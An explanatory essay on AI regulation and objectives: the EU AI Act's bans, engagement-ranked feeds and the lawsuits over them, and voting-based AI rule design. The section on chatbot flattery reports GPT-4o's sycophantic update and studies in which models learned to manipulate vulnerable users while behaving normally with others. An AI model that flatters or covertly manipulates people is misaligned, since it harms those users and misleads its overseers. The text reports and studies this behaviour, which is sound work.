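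Police can also legally predict where crime will happen rather than who will commit it, for example by mapping likely burglaries. But the ban could apply if a district's score is added to a resident's personal profile. Predictions about administrative offences are legal too, so a benefits agency may face different rules depending on whether the law treats a false claim as a crime.

### Emotions at work and in education

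Lawmakers banned emotion inference in workplaces and schools for two reasons. They doubted the science, since people express feelings differently across cultures and situations. They also worried about the power that employers and schools have over the people they watch.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a call centre may not use software to detect anger in its employees' voices, but it may use it on customers, even on the same call, for example to help staff cope with angry callers. Unreliable software can't be the only reason for the ban, because that would have given lawmakers as much reason to protect customers. A customer can hang up, but an employee may miss a promotion because of how she sounded. The ban would therefore still make sense if the software became perfect, and workers might need it even more.

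The ban depends on the method as well as the setting. It covers emotions inferred from the body, including from the way a person types, but not from the words they write. An employer can apparently scan staff emails for resentment if the software doesn't analyse keystroke rhythm. A university can track where students look during an online exam, but cannot check whether they seem anxious. Tiredness does not count as an emotion, so haulage firms can still use software that detects drowsy drivers.

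### Methods, not aims

Article 5 restricts how people may pursue profit, efficiency or attention, but it does not forbid maximising them. The insurer can aim for accurate prices and the call centre for polite staff, provided they avoid the banned methods. The ban on face scraping applies whatever the company wants its database for.

The bans on manipulation and exploitation come closest to forbidding an objective, because they cover systems "with the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour. Since the effect is enough, a company cannot defend itself by saying it only wanted to sell more. But the bans also require significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it. An app that holds people's attention for hours does not violate Article 5 for that reason alone, though the EU has other rules on addictive design.

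Bans on methods are easier to enforce than bans on aims. An inspector can find out whether a system analyses voices but, as the example of the shirt company showed, cannot tell from a model what its designer's motives were. Aims like profit are also so common that banning them would outlaw thousands of harmless products. However, under a ban on methods, a company with a harmful aim can look for a method that the list leaves out.

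### The argument for drawing boundaries

The EU could instead have allowed these systems and required their makers to build people's concerns into the objective. The municipality that scores residents could lose points for every person it treats harshly, much as the clinic manager subtracted 0.4 for each missing village appointment. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, argue against relying on any single number in this way. They recommend imitating the legal system, which mostly responds to problems with prohibitions and otherwise leaves people free to act.

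One argument for bans is that people disagree about values. Some think fairness means applying the same rules to everyone, while others think it means similar results for different groups, and a single objective has to balance the two. A ban can often avoid this dispute because people can support it for different reasons. For example, a trade unionist who distrusts employers and a psychologist who distrusts the software can both support the ban on using AI to read workers' emotions.

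Kloumann and Tygert also use a surprising result that the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961. Suppose a city measures three unrelated things about a resident: how promptly she pays her taxes, how safely she drives and how quickly she returns library books. On each scale, 0 is a fixed reference point, higher is better, and the measurement contains independent, normally distributed random error with a variance of 1. The obvious method is to take each measurement at face value. But whatever the true values are, the city can reduce the expected total of the squared errors by multiplying all three measurements by

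1 − 1 / (the sum of the squared measurements)

If the resident scores 2 for taxes, 2 for driving and 1 for books, the squares add up to 9, and the city's estimate for her driving is 2 × 8/9, or about 1.78. If she had scored 4 for books, the squares would add up to 24 and the estimate for her driving would be about 1.92. Minimising the total error leads the city to judge her driving partly by her library record, although the two are unrelated.

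The problem comes from adding the errors together. The method reduces the expected total error but can make an individual estimate worse, and a city that cared only about driving could measure driving alone. So the example is a good warning about social scoring, which adds up unrelated parts of a person's life, but not an argument against optimisation in general.

Companies still optimise within the limits that prohibitions set. A call centre that is forbidden to analyse its employees' voices, for example, has a reason to start analysing transcripts. Kloumann and Tygert accept that such limits can fail if too many people test them, so they want the authorities to react quickly and judges to settle hard cases.

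### Vague words and uneven protection

Companies cannot be sure what phrases such as "significant harm" and "disproportionate" cover. The European Commission's guidelines explain the eight prohibitions in more than 130 pages, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the words mean. Until it does, some companies may abandon legal products out of caution, and others may take the risk of selling illegal ones. A numerical weight on harm in an algorithm's objective would be more precise, but the weight could still be wrong.

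The police exceptions are more controversial. Officers may use live face recognition to look for an abducted child, prevent an imminent attack or find someone suspected of certain crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country that wants these exceptions must pass its own law, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency the police can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours and delete everything if it is refused. These conditions give the police an authorisation that a private company would lack, and a ban without exceptions could lead to deaths. The exemption for national security is harder to defend, because the Act imposes none of these conditions on it.

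People at borders also get less protection than workers. The ban on emotion inference protects a border guard, who is at work, but not the asylum seeker the guard is questioning. Software that infers the asylum seeker's emotions could be legal, though it would count as high-risk and have to meet safety requirements. If unequal power is a reason to protect call-centre staff, it is at least as strong a reason here. Under the guidelines, however, a system that monitors migrants in a camp over time to estimate who will abscond may count as illegal social scoring.

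The bans can also block useful software. An employer may not use emotion-reading software to spot burnout or depression among staff, because the European Commission interprets the medical exception narrowly. If such software worked, some people would get help sooner, but they might also lose their jobs once the employer knew, and constant monitoring can cause stress. A clinic that patients visit by choice could offer the same test without giving the employer the result, so in this case the ban seems to do little harm.

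### The 2026 amendment

The original list did not mention "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added them, describing such images as sexual violence, especially against women. It also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic images. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, but both bans apply only from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

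Lawmakers had to avoid outlawing every image generator that someone might misuse. A supplier violates the Act if its system is intended to make the forbidden material. It also violates the Act if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material without much technical skill and the supplier has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Reasonable steps can include filters, usage restrictions and ways to report abuse. A business or public body that uses the system violates the Act only if it is trying to produce the material.

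The new bans in Article 5 work partly like a safety standard. Explicit consent from the person shown makes an intimate image legal, and good safeguards keep a general image generator outside the prohibition. The standard for safeguards will also change, because the European Union expects them to match the state of the art. *Chapter II*, an independent online guide to the Act, describes Article 5 as having no "compliance route", which is too simple for these bans.

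The bans are also deliberately narrow. The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons, physically impossible bodies or pictures of unidentifiable people. It mainly targets those who supply nudification apps. Someone who uses one at home on a picture of a classmate may fall outside the Act because of its exemption for personal use, though criminal law may still apply.

The amendment shows how hard it is to react as quickly as Kloumann and Tygert recommend. An app called DeepNude was already making fake nude images from photographs of women in 2019, more than seven years before the European ban takes effect.

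### Fines and enforcement

The eight original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms in *Prohibited practices*. The rules on fines took effect six months later. The maximum fine for breaking a ban is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover, the highest penalty in the Act.

Some of the forbidden practices were probably illegal anyway. A Dutch court had already stopped SyRI, and Poland gave up a system for scoring unemployed people after it was found unconstitutional. The European Commission thinks indiscriminate face scraping has no legal basis under data protection law. But Article 5 lets regulators act against the seller of a system before anyone has used it. When they inspect a scoring system, its maker and user must show that it is legitimate, which is close to what Wang and colleagues wanted for predictive tools.

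National regulators enforce most of the bans. The 2026 amendment gives the European Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for many systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. For those platforms, the European Union wants officials to start with the risk assessments and audits that companies must already carry out under the Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms.

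## Social media feeds ranked for engagement

The AI Act bans harmful manipulation, but it does not stop a company from trying to maximise the time people spend in its app. Most large social media companies do something close to this by showing each user the posts most likely to produce engagement, such as likes, comments, shares and viewing time. Critics object that these feeds work partly by bypassing people's judgement. If they are right, predicting people's reactions more accurately would make the problem worse.

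### How the ranking works

When someone opens an app, a program collects posts it could show her. For each post, it estimates the probability of each kind of reaction from what she and similar users have done before. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results and sorts the posts by their totals.

Suppose the program is ranking two posts for a user called Ana: a friend's photo of a new baby and a stranger's attack on a politician. A like has a weight of 1 and a reshare a weight of 5. The company is deciding whether to give a comment a weight of 2 or 5.

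| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a reshare | Score if a comment counts for 2 | Score if a comment counts for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby photo | 30% | 2% | 1% | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Political attack | 5% | 6% | 3% | 0.32 | 0.50 |

Raising the weight on comments from the lower value to the higher one makes Ana see the attack post before the baby post, although neither her tastes nor the predictions have changed. The order switches at a comment weight of 3.75.

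In April 2023 Twitter's program made ten predictions about each tweet, including whether the user would reply or linger for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). The weights Twitter published for these predictions that spring included 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for reporting the tweet. Somebody has to choose the weights, because data can supply only the probabilities. Companies usually test different versions on different groups of users, and favour the versions that keep people coming back.

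### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over news and videos that people watched passively. He expected people to spend less time on the site but get more out of it.

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave thousands of internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal* and to American regulators. They showed that Facebook had counted a like as 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text as 5, and a substantial comment as 30. At 30 points per comment, the political attack in Ana's feed would score 2.00 and the baby photo 0.95. The documents also suggested that Facebook had a less generous motive for the change, which was to reverse a decline in commenting and posting.

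Facebook's researchers warned that misinformation and hostile posts were unusually common among reshares. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had started posting more attacks because attacks now spread further. One Polish party's staff estimated that their posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Employees proposed extending a fix that had already worked for posts about health and politics. According to notes of a 2020 meeting, Zuckerberg would not extend it if this materially reduced the interactions Facebook was counting.

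Facebook replied that a ranking change had not caused the world's divisions, which in the United States had been growing for decades before the company existed. It also said that people exploit any ranking system, and that it had a team working to limit the damage. The first point is fair, and the parties may have exaggerated Facebook's role in their own behaviour. But the documents also record a useful test from September 2020, when Facebook cut the weight of an angry-face reaction, once equal to five likes, to zero. According to the *Washington Post*, Facebook's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were just as active as before.

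### Do users want what the ranking gives them?

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues put this question to 806 American Twitter users (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

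Users liked the ranked tweets very slightly better overall than the unranked ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much the answers normally vary). They liked the ranked political tweets less than the unranked ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site when it ranks their tweets.

A much larger trial also found that ranking increases use. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to study more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. For three months, a randomly selected group saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the normal ranking. The group with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms.

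Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which are what people choose, and stated preferences, which are what they say they want. Engagement ranking serves revealed preferences much better than stated ones, at least for politics.

### Does the ranking make people more hostile?

Twitter's ranking selected tweets that were angrier than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. The selected tweets also expressed more hostility to the reader's political opponents, and readers felt worse about those opponents after seeing these tweets. The chronological tweets all came from accounts that the readers followed, so people's choice to follow angry accounts does not fully explain these differences.

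Guess and colleagues, by contrast, found no detectable effect on political attitudes, including feelings about the other party. In *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, Garcia (2023) thought that this trial and three related studies showed the limits of changing feeds to reduce polarisation.

Milli and colleagues asked how people felt straight after reading a tweet, while Guess and colleagues asked about their general attitudes weeks or months into the trial. The chronological feed reduced uncivil posts on Facebook but increased political and untrustworthy ones on both platforms, so the effects may have cancelled out. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues also argued in *Science* in 2024 that the emergency measures Meta introduced against misinformation around the election made the normal ranking look better than usual.

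*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes a later experiment that changed the ranking of only one kind of content. During the 2024 election campaign, the researchers reordered the feeds of 1,256 people on X (formerly Twitter), using a browser extension that did not require X's permission. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility or contempt for democracy, such as support for political violence, and marked posts that showed at least four.

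After three days with the normal feed, some participants spent a week with the marked posts moved far down the feed, and others spent a week with extra marked posts added. Control groups kept the normal feed. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Effect, compared with a control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
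| Anger while reading, out of 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while reading, out of 100 | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The two-degree change is about as large as the cooling in Americans' feelings towards the other party over three years. But the estimated effect of showing fewer hostile posts is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and nobody checked whether the warmer feelings lasted. The effects on anger and sadness had already gone by the final survey.

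Piccardi and colleagues found that showing people fewer hostile posts had no significant effect on engagement, and suggest that a platform could make this change at little cost. That is uncertain, because people who saw fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46 per cent of what they saw, compared with 0.74 per cent in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, a company would notice losing more than a third of its reshares.

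Another experiment on X may explain why switching off the ranking in 2020 had so little effect on attitudes. According to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), the researchers suspected that a ranked feed has lasting effects, so removing it later changes little. In their 2023 trial, turning the ranking on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their opinions to the right, while turning it off for others had no comparable effect. One reason is that the ranking had led people to follow new accounts, which stayed in their feeds after it was turned off. Turning the ranking on did not make people significantly more hostile to the other party, which agrees with the 2020 result.

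There is good evidence that engagement ranking shows people angrier posts, and reasonable evidence that removing the most hostile ones helps a little. Evidence on whether ranking as a whole has made societies more divided is weak. None of these trials could measure how ranking changes what people write, because the participants were too small a share of users to change the incentives for everyone who posts. The Polish party's complaint suggests that this effect could be larger than the effects the trials measured.

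### Getting round people's judgement

Ana may read the attack on the politician because she wants to understand the argument, or because she can't look away. The ranking gives the post the same score either way, so it will promote whatever holds her attention most easily, even if nobody at the company intends to exploit her.

*How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (Isola, 2026) describes how feeds can keep a user scrolling. The next post may be dull or delightful, and she can only find out by scrolling, much as a gambler has to pull a slot machine's lever. Infinite scroll and autoplay remove the moments at which she might have stopped, notifications bring her back, and over time she may become less able to stop.

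Philosophers disagree about when influence of this kind counts as manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined online manipulation in 2019 as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. But many users know what infinite scroll is doing to them, so its influence on them is not hidden. Michael Klenk has proposed that manipulation is careless rather than hidden, meaning that the manipulator wants an effect and does not care whether the method helps the other person see good reasons. Klenk's account fits engagement ranking better, because the engagement score does not take into account whether users see good reasons.

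The objection applies even when a company measures exactly what it wants, so it differs from a complaint about a bad proxy. Suppose the company wants attention to sell to advertisers and measures it perfectly. Some of that attention still comes from people who would have stopped if they had thought about it. The company wrongs them by how it gets their attention, much as a salesman wrongs a customer by getting her drunk before she signs, even if she needed the car.

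Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song paid people to reduce their phone use and let them set limits on their own apps. In 2022 they estimated that self-control problems accounted for 31 per cent of social media use. The estimate depends on their economic model, but it suggests that most use is chosen. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to reward every minute equally, but a weaker reason to reject personalised feeds themselves.

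### Clicks, surveys and other objectives

Defenders of engagement ranking argue that clicks measure what people want more accurately than surveys do. People tell researchers that they want serious news but watch cat videos. Twitter's users could switch to the chronological feed at any time. Some of the demand for nasty content also comes from the audience. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which viewers often reached extremist videos on YouTube through subscriptions and outside links, although researchers had earlier suspected that the site's recommendations led people to them step by step.

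A choice shows only what someone prefers among the options available. In 2023, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok for four weeks, and the average was $59. The same students would pay an average of $28 to have most students at their university, including themselves, leave. Many used TikTok only because everyone else did, and a platform could not learn this from their clicks.

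A second defence is that every feed ranks by something. A chronological feed rewards accounts that post constantly, and in the 2020 trial it showed people more untrustworthy content. This is a good reply to the claim that newest-first is neutral, but it does not justify ranking by engagement, because a company that has to choose an objective can choose a better one.

The obvious option is to ask users what they want to see. In the example, suppose the program also predicts whether Ana would say she wants more posts like this one, and gives a yes a weight of 0.5. If the chance of a yes is 60 per cent for the baby post and 20 per cent for the attack post, their scores become 0.75 and 0.60, and the baby post ranks first again even when a comment has a weight of 5.

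Milli and colleagues took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and kept the ten that person most wanted. These were less angry and less partisan than the tweets Twitter selected. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People who are asked what they want may choose to see less that challenges their views.

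Using hostility to break ties worked better. When a user liked two tweets equally, the less hostile one won. This greatly reduced hostile tweets without increasing the share from the user's own side. However, the pool of tweets was tiny, and half of it came from Twitter's own ranking. A platform also rarely has survey answers and would have to predict most of them. If it demotes hostility that users did not ask it to demote, people can reasonably question whether a private company has the right to do so.

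### American laws and lawsuits

California's law on children's feeds closely follows the distinction between revealed and stated preferences. It forbids companies to give minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Verdict's *US judge upholds California ban on addictive feeds for minors* explains that the law targets feeds based on users' behaviour rather than their explicit preferences. A 15-year-old can still get posts from accounts she has chosen to follow.

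NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, argued that selecting posts is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. In September 2025 an appeals court rejected most of its claims but blocked a rule about hiding likes, according to CNA's *California limits on 'addictive' social media feeds for children largely upheld*. Meta, Google and TikTok then challenged California's law again. In August 2026 a judge refused for the second time that month to suspend it, ruling that algorithms that predict what users will find interesting are not protected speech, as Field (2026) reports in *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. Companies must start estimating users' ages in January 2027.

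New York passed a similar law in June 2024, but it will not take effect until 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the rules. She published a draft of them in September 2025. Florida went further and banned accounts for children under 14 on platforms that combine algorithms with features such as autoplay. On 14 October 2026 an appeals court allowed Florida to enforce the ban while the case over it continues, according to CBS News' *Appeals court lets Florida enforce social media ban for kids under 14*.

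Lawsuits have put more money at stake. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. Both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The companies have since settled several other cases. *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports that the next test trials should begin in March 2027. About 9,800 injury claims were pending in November, according to Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*.

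Meta's largest settlement came in August 2026, when it agreed to pay nearly all US states up to $18 billion over ten years without admitting wrongdoing. The deal will limit users under 18 to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram unless a parent allows more, and will block them from most of both apps from midnight to 6 a.m. But Anadolu Agency's *What will change for teens after Meta's landmark settlement?* notes that Meta can keep its personalised recommendations. Teenagers can choose a chronological feed, and parents who supervise an account can make it the default. The deal still needed a judge's approval when the parties announced it.

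In The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026), Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified against the company, compared the time limit to allowing two hours of cigarettes a day. The comparison assumes that the recommendations are harmful in any amount, which the experiments do not show. He is right that the limit does not change what the algorithm optimises, so the company still has a strong incentive to keep teenagers on the feed for the full two hours.

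### European action on addictive design

The European Commission is applying the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, to addictive design. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok's design could put users into "autopilot mode". It told TikTok to consider phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective breaks and adapting its recommendations. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July the Commission provisionally objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*.

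In November the Commission told TikTok to change its main feed because of a "rabbit hole effect" that could expose children and vulnerable users to harmful content. TikTok rejected this too, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). Fines under the Act can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

Two proposed laws would add specific rules. According to Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, the KIDS Act, which the Commission presented in September 2026, would ban social media designs that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive use by minors. The ban would cover endless feeds without meaningful breaks, for example. The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November, would let adults turn off features such as autoplay. The National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* points out that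 regulators would not have to prove that a forbidden design had distorted anyone's decision. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text of both proposals.

The off switch has disappointed some members of the Parliament. Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian social democrat, objected in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* that the switch leaves responsibility with users, although the apps are designed to undermine their choice. Her group wants addictive features to stay off until a user asks for them. This follows from the objection about judgement. People are unlikely to look for the setting if the feature works by keeping them from stopping to think, but someone who turns autoplay on has at least decided to have it.

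### Flattery by chatbots

Chatbots can learn to please people in a similar way. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI said the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained that the failure came after it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. The new version did well in automated tests and in trials with a small group of users, so OpenAI released it even though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off.

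Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers more highly and trusted it more. Replacing clicks with stated preferences, such as a thumbs-up, therefore does not protect people from answers designed to please them.

Some users are also more at risk than others. In 2024 experiments by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues, language models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate the users who rewarded manipulation. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else. Real users are more complicated than simulated ones, but the result shows how a good average rating can hide serious harm to a few people.

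AI developers have since published rules against optimising for engagement or approval. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, tells them not to be sycophantic. In August 2025, OpenAI said that it did not measure ChatGPT's success by time spent or clicks. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should not flatter people or optimise for engagement or reliance. It accepts reliance that people would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who wants working code but doesn't want to learn programming might endorse relying on Claude to write it.

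That standard is close to what critics of engagement ranking want, but it is much harder to measure than clicks. A company can ask people a month later whether they are glad of the advice, though few will answer and some will still be influenced by it. The rules are also largely voluntary. The EU's proposed KIDS Act would make some of them binding where children are concerned, according to The National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act*. Providers of chatbots and AI companions would have to take measures against emotional dependency.

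## Can legitimacy be written into the objective?

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own rules against flattery, and a user who agrees with all of those rules can still ask why the companies get to write them. An engineer might try to answer by making legitimacy part of the objective, so that the system looks for the fairest rule or the one most people would vote for. Two research teams published working versions of these ideas in 2022.

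### Taxes learned in a simulation

Stephan Zheng and colleagues, most of them at the software company Salesforce, built the AI Economist to design income taxes. In its simulated world, a few workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses to earn coins. Some are better builders than others, so their incomes differ. A planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket and shares the revenue equally among the workers.

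The workers and the planner both use reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error which actions bring a higher reward. The workers' reward rises with income and falls with effort. The planner learns to raise a social welfare function, a formula that combines many people's wellbeing into one score. Each side must keep adapting to the other, since a skilled worker may stop building if the planner taxes the top bracket too heavily.

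The main version of the score multiplies total income by a measure of equality that runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same. In a 2020 version of the study, the learned taxes scored 16 per cent higher than a standard method based on the work of the economist Emmanuel Saez. They stayed ahead even though the workers found a way to pay less tax by alternating between high and low incomes. In a test with people recruited online, however, the learned taxes scored only about as well as the standard method.

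Multiplying the two quantities sounds like an even-handed compromise between growth and equality. But with four workers, the score works out to exactly

2 × the poorest worker's income + 1.33 × the second poorest's + 0.67 × the third poorest's + 0 × the richest's

An extra coin for the richest worker leaves the score unchanged, because the rise in inequality cancels the rise in total income. Incomes of 10, 20, 30 and 140 therefore score 67, while incomes of 20, 30, 40 and 70 score 107, although their total is 40 coins lower. Many people would accept that result, and many would not. The program can find the taxes that best suit a set of weights, but it can't show that the weights are right.

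Zheng and colleagues used the system only in simulations meant to inform policy. Later researchers have made the simulated economies more lifelike. In 2025, Seth Karten and colleagues replaced the workers with language models playing Americans of different incomes and backgrounds, and had them vote periodically.

### A rule trained to win votes

In Democratic AI, built by Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind, voters judge what is fair. Four people play a game in which each starts with some coins, and often one player has more than the others. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule then determines how to share it out.

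Suppose a rich player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while three poor players have 2 each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Three obvious rules would divide it very differently.

| Rule | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Everyone gets back what their own contribution earned | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Payment in proportion to the fraction of their coins each player gave | 2.5 | 5.0 |

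The researchers recorded how people played and voted under different rules, and trained neural networks to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. New human players then tried the learned rule and a rival rule designed by people, and voted on which to use in another round. The learned rule won a majority of the votes. It resembled the last rule in the table, but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins.

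Members of the same team later built a system for political discussion, which Michael Tessler and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024. A language model reads the opinions of a small group and drafts several statements the group might support. The system predicts how each member would rank the drafts, then counts the predicted rankings as votes to choose one. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time.

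### Is a predicted vote a vote?

Koster's players actually voted, so within the game they had to some extent agreed to the winning rule. But the researchers had chosen the game and the rival rules, and the players could not propose another. If a model predicted that people who had never played would vote for the learned rule, and a government imposed it on them for that reason, they would not have authorised it.

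A man who takes his neighbour's car without asking does not have her permission, even if he correctly predicted that she would lend it. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar point in 1973 about agreements that people would have made in imaginary circumstances, writing that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all".

A more accurate forecast would not help, because a real vote lets people do things that a forecast can't do for them. They can argue beforehand, change their minds, surprise everyone, and throw out a government that half of them supported last time.

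There is a strong argument for giving elected politicians forecasts of what voters want, as advice. Politicians already have to guess, most public decisions never go to a vote, and a good forecast might represent non-voters better than a politician who ignores them. But voters can dismiss a politician who guesses wrong. A model would be answerable in the same way only if somebody had the power to switch it off on the voters' behalf, and its authority would then come from that arrangement rather than from its accuracy.

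A rule can also win a vote by mistreating the minority. In a group of one rich and three poor players, a rule that takes everything from the rich player could win three votes to one. Koster and colleagues acknowledged the danger of a tyranny of the majority and said they were not proposing government by AI.

### Three players and no winner

A system told to find the majority's choice sometimes can't, because there isn't one. Suppose three players have to divide 12 coins and are considering three rules.

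| Rule | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 2 | 6 |

If each player votes for whichever rule pays them more, Y beats X with the votes of players 2 and 3, Z beats Y with the votes of players 1 and 3, and X beats Z with the votes of players 1 and 2. No rule beats both of the others. If the players vote on two rules first and then put the winner against the third, whoever sets the order can choose the result. For example, X wins if the first vote is between Y and Z, because Z wins that vote and then loses to X.

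The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. They are hard to avoid in disputes over dividing money, because whenever one player has any coins, the other two can outvote that player and split those coins between themselves. Every possible division of the 12 coins therefore loses to some other division.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that a cleverer voting method would not remove the difficulty. His theorem covers any method that combines the rankings of two or more voters into one ranking for the group, when there are at least three options. He set five conditions:

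- The method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group's ranking is complete and consistent, so if X ranks above Y and Y above Z, X ranks above Z.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No single voter dictates the group's ranking whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions. People who still want to combine rankings have to give up one of them or collect more information.

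Duncan Black had shown in 1948 that the trouble disappears if the options lie on a line, such as tax rates from low to high, and voters like an option less the further it is from their favourite. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite then beats every other option. But somebody has to put the issue on a line, for example by asking how high a tax should be and leaving who gets the money off the ballot.

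Another way out is to let other options affect the ranking of X and Y, as point systems do. Suppose five voters give 2 points to their favourite option, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. Three rank A first, B second and C third, while two rank B first, C second and A third. B wins with 7 points, ahead of A with 6 and C with 2. If C drops out, A beats B by three votes to two. Whoever controls the list of options can therefore change the winner by adding an option that no voter ranks first.

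A group can also consider how much people gain or lose, not only how they rank the options. Social welfare functions do this, but someone then has to decide how much one person's coin matters compared with another's, as Zheng's team did when it gave the richest worker's coins a weight of zero. Or the group can treat X, Y and Z as tied and draw lots. That gives each player 4 coins on average, which seems fair enough here, but the group would not have chosen the winning rule.

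Each of these methods helps some people and hurts others, so choosing one is a political decision that Arrow's theorem does not settle. The theorem applies to parliaments too. The political scientist William Riker concluded in 1982 that cycles and agenda-setting make talk of "the will of the people" nearly meaningless, and Gerry Mackie replied in 2003 that real cycles are rare. Even if Mackie is right, a parliament has no better formula than an engineer. Its advantage is that its members can object to the procedure and change it, and voters know whom to blame.

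### Consent, public reasons and equal influence

A system can meet its maker's objective perfectly and openly, and still serve one group at the expense of others. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats this as separate from badly specified goals and poor information, because fixing either doesn't settle whose goals count. LaCroix concludes that institutions have to keep managing such conflicts, and that engineers can't settle them in advance.

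Stone and Mittelstadt test three answers to the question of who may hold power, assuming that different answers suit different kinds of decision.

Consent works only if people know what they are agreeing to and can reasonably refuse. Many people don't know that an automated system is judging them, and few could understand a model that combines millions of features. A defendant cannot choose a court that doesn't use risk scores. A family may be able to find a school that doesn't use an algorithm for admissions, but it could be too far away. Poor people have the fewest alternatives, so if legitimacy depended on consent, illegitimate systems would fall mostly on them. Stone and Mittelstadt think consent can justify low-stakes systems at best.

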